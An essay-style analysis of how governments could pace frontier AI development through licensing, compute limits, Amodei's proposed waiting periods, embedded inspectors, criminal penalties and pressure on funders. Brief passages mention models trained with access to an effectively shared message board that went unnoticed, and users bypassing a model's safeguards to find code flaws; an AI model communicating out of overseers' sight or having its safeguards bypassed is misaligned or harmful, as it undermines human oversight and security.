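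Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, and sets out the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. President Trump's June 2 executive order on AI had stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing, but Conner argues that after the government withdrew Anthropic's models, no developer could treat its requests as voluntary. That is plausible, although OpenAI might have agreed anyway to stay on good terms with a government that is also its customer.

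### Chips and computing power

A limit on computing power applies before training, so it can stop a developer that never intends to release anything. It also works on a founder with outside money, who could pay a tax on computing and train the model anyway.

To get around a limit on chips, a founder would have to smuggle them, rent them abroad under another name, or do more with fewer. The government can detect the first two by tracking chip sales and large data centers. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the Commerce Department track where American chips go and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without other countries' help.

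Better methods are harder to stop. If researchers halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, a fixed limit on computing power would allow eight times as much progress after three years. Tech Policy Press warns that developers can structure their training to stay under a threshold, or improve a finished model with further training that uses little computing power. It recommends using a threshold to decide which models to examine rather than to measure danger. A regulator would also have to lower the limit as methods improved, which would require knowing about methods that laboratories keep secret.

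### Amodei's speed limit

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a more direct limit on the pace of research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law for the most advanced developers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, summarizes its main requirements:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally.
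- The government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories.
- After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait before using it to improve the next one.
- A developer whose models became more capable without becoming correspondingly safer would have to stop training or deploying them.

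Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. If every model has to help build its successor, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. The rule would hardly matter if each generation took a year to build. But Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, expects that fully automated research could produce, every day, a leap that used to take three to six months. A 60-day wait would then increase the time between leaps from one day to 61.

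Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait for each generation of AI, which would allow 26 generations a year. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) finds this hopelessly inadequate. Häggström imagines that once AI starts rapidly improving itself, it might need only six more generations to reach the level he fears. Over six generations, Anthropic's wait would add 84 days, while the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months.

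Anthropic has also delayed the main phase of training its next model from November until at least January, and moved more than 100 staff from capability research to safety and security. Both measures slow it down in a race where Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. But Amodei calls the measures experiments, so Anthropic can drop them if a rival catches up. A law that bound every developer would remove that reason to drop them, and in Gan's model a common limit on speed reduces the risk far more than restraint by one laboratory.

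If the law copied Anthropic's exemption for safety research, a founder determined to win could get round a compulsory wait by labelling capability research as safety work. Or the laboratory could make many small improvements, none significant enough to trigger the wait. To catch either, inspectors would have to know which model ran which experiment and why. They can't learn that from satellite photographs or sales records.

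### Inspectors and prison

That is one reason Amodei wants evaluators inside the laboratories. They would have access similar to an employee's and work somewhat like the supervisors that regulators place in banks. They couldn't force a laboratory to stop, but they could report problems to someone with the power to do so.

A founder who wanted to evade these controls would have to run the forbidden experiment on computers the government didn't know about and persuade everyone involved to keep quiet. Chip records would make it harder to hide the computers, and whistleblower protection would make it harder to keep people quiet. The government would also have to check that the evaluators weren't hoping for a job at the company.

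Inspectors might be most useful at a laboratory that isn't hiding anything, because they could find problems the laboratory itself has missed. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what was effectively a shared message board, and that the company discovered this only after the attack on Hugging Face. But outsiders may not spot what thousands of employees have missed.

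A developer can't pass a prison sentence on to an insurer or a shareholder. Prison also stops them from running a laboratory, whether they were motivated by money, prestige or curiosity. But it can do this only after the offense. Before then it is only a threat, which a sufficiently determined founder may ignore. For example, He Jiankui's three-year sentence for his gene-editing experiment interrupted his career after he had already done the experiment.

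Criminal law is likely to deter an optimistic founder more if it punishes training without a license than if it punishes causing a disaster. The founder may be sure that no disaster will happen, but would almost certainly know whether the company has a license. The licensing rule would also be easier to enforce, because prosecutors would only have to prove who ordered the training, not what that person believed about the danger.

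A founder could move to a country without such a law, or leave it unclear who made the decision so that no individual seemed responsible. Requiring one named executive to sign off on each training run would help with the second problem.

### What can go wrong

Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to protect itself from competition. The November plan would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so it wouldn't burden most start-ups. But a newcomer would face the full requirements as soon as it threatened the leaders, and delaying everyone equally preserves the leader's advantage. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei published the plan. Investors may have expected the law to help Anthropic, or they may just have been relieved that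 the proposed measures weren't harsher.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, would rather leave safety to the developers. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the laboratories they could slow down without the government's help, and argued for product liability instead of an approval system. In *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic." The case for limits is weak if he is right about the danger, but if he is wrong, his approach relies on companies slowing down voluntarily in a race, or on damages they may not expect to pay. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that people outside Anthropic received Amodei's November plan coldly.

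The June order also shows how a regulator can make a mistake. Anthropic understood that the government was worried that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking it to read some code and fix the flaws. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but many independent experts also objected. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order. Fortune (2026) quotes the letter's warning that taking the best tools away from defenders without good reason was dangerous while adversaries were advancing rapidly.

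A mistaken limit can do more harm than a mistaken tax because people can't pay to avoid it. A hospital that badly needed Mythos 5 to find holes in its network could have paid a 20% tax, but during the ban it couldn't get the model at any price. A regulator could reduce this harm by exempting trusted users, as Lutnick did two weeks later, but letting the government choose who gets access creates another problem.

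The government finished its framework for reviewing new models in August but hasn't published it. Conner notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers, and imagines an administration secretly giving its own party early access to a powerful model before an election. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains why the nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing to see the framework. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks any such power will inevitably become a political tool, however good the original intentions. Publishing the rules and letting developers appeal to a court would reduce the danger of abuse, but it would also tell a developer that wanted to evade the rules more about where the limits lie.

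Some research might also move abroad. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that American limits threaten to slow innovation and help Chinese rivals. *The State of AI* reports that after the June order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned other leaders about relying too heavily on American technology. A frontier laboratory is harder to move than a single inventor because it needs enormous data centers, and American chip controls can still apply to it overseas. But a ban on releases in the United States does not stop a foreign rival that already has the chips.

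### When obedience depends on motive

The June order worked within hours because Anthropic obeyed it. A more defiant company might have kept the models running and gone to court, where it would have had a reasonable case. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, but applied it to nearly all foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that letting someone send questions to a model counts as exporting it, since the user never sees the weights or the code. Another company made a similar argument in a lawsuit it filed on June 23.

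Cooperation also helped Anthropic get its models back. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes intense daily talks between the company and the government. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). We can't tell from this whether a founder who cared only about winning would have cooperated as readily. Such a founder might have, since every week off the market costs a laboratory revenue it could spend on the race.

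Developers motivated by prestige would probably find it harder to hide unauthorized work than those motivated by curiosity. A founder who wants credit for building the first AGI eventually has to announce it, which would reveal that the company had trained it without permission. He Jiankui kept his gene-editing experiment from the authorities, but the announcement that made him famous also led to his arrest. A researcher who only wants to see whether something works never has to tell anyone, so inspections and chip limits matter more for developers motivated by curiosity. A rule that denies official recognition and patents to unlicensed work would matter more for those motivated by prestige.

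A developer's motives matter least for controls that don't depend on its cooperation. A chipmaker can refuse to deliver chips no matter what the developer wants. But evaluators looking for hidden dangers need staff to explain how the model works and which results worried them. A resentful laboratory could answer every question truthfully but volunteer nothing. A company with a strong safety mission would probably tell inspectors more, so inspections may work better at the companies that need less oversight.

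### Going through the funders

A government can also deter the people who pay for the research. Suppose a founder needs $10 billion for an unlicensed training run, and investors expect to get $12 billion back. If there is a 30% chance that a court will confiscate everything the project earns, the investors expect only $8.4 billion and refuse. The founder might value being first at $50 billion and accept the same risk, but can't go ahead without the investors' money.

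To control developers through their funders, the government doesn't need to know what the founder wants, but it does need to know where the money comes from. A law would also have to make funders lose something, because shareholders in a limited company normally can't lose more than they invested. It could withhold legal protection from loans for unlicensed projects, or make lenders and cloud companies check for a license before they provide money or computers. Lenders and cloud companies would then have a financial reason to ask questions, though they would probably check the paperwork rather than the model's safety.

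Anthropic still needs outsiders' money, but its founders control the general vote, so investors can withhold new money more easily than they can change the company's plans. Investors also lose influence as an AI company earns more, because a company that can pay for its next model from sales doesn't need their approval to fund it.

Financial pressure works only on funders who want a financial return, so it won't restrain a state that is willing to lose money, or a billionaire who wants to be remembered for funding the first AGI. A chip supplier that owns shares in a laboratory might not worry much about losing its investment, but it would probably worry about losing its license to sell chips to everyone else.
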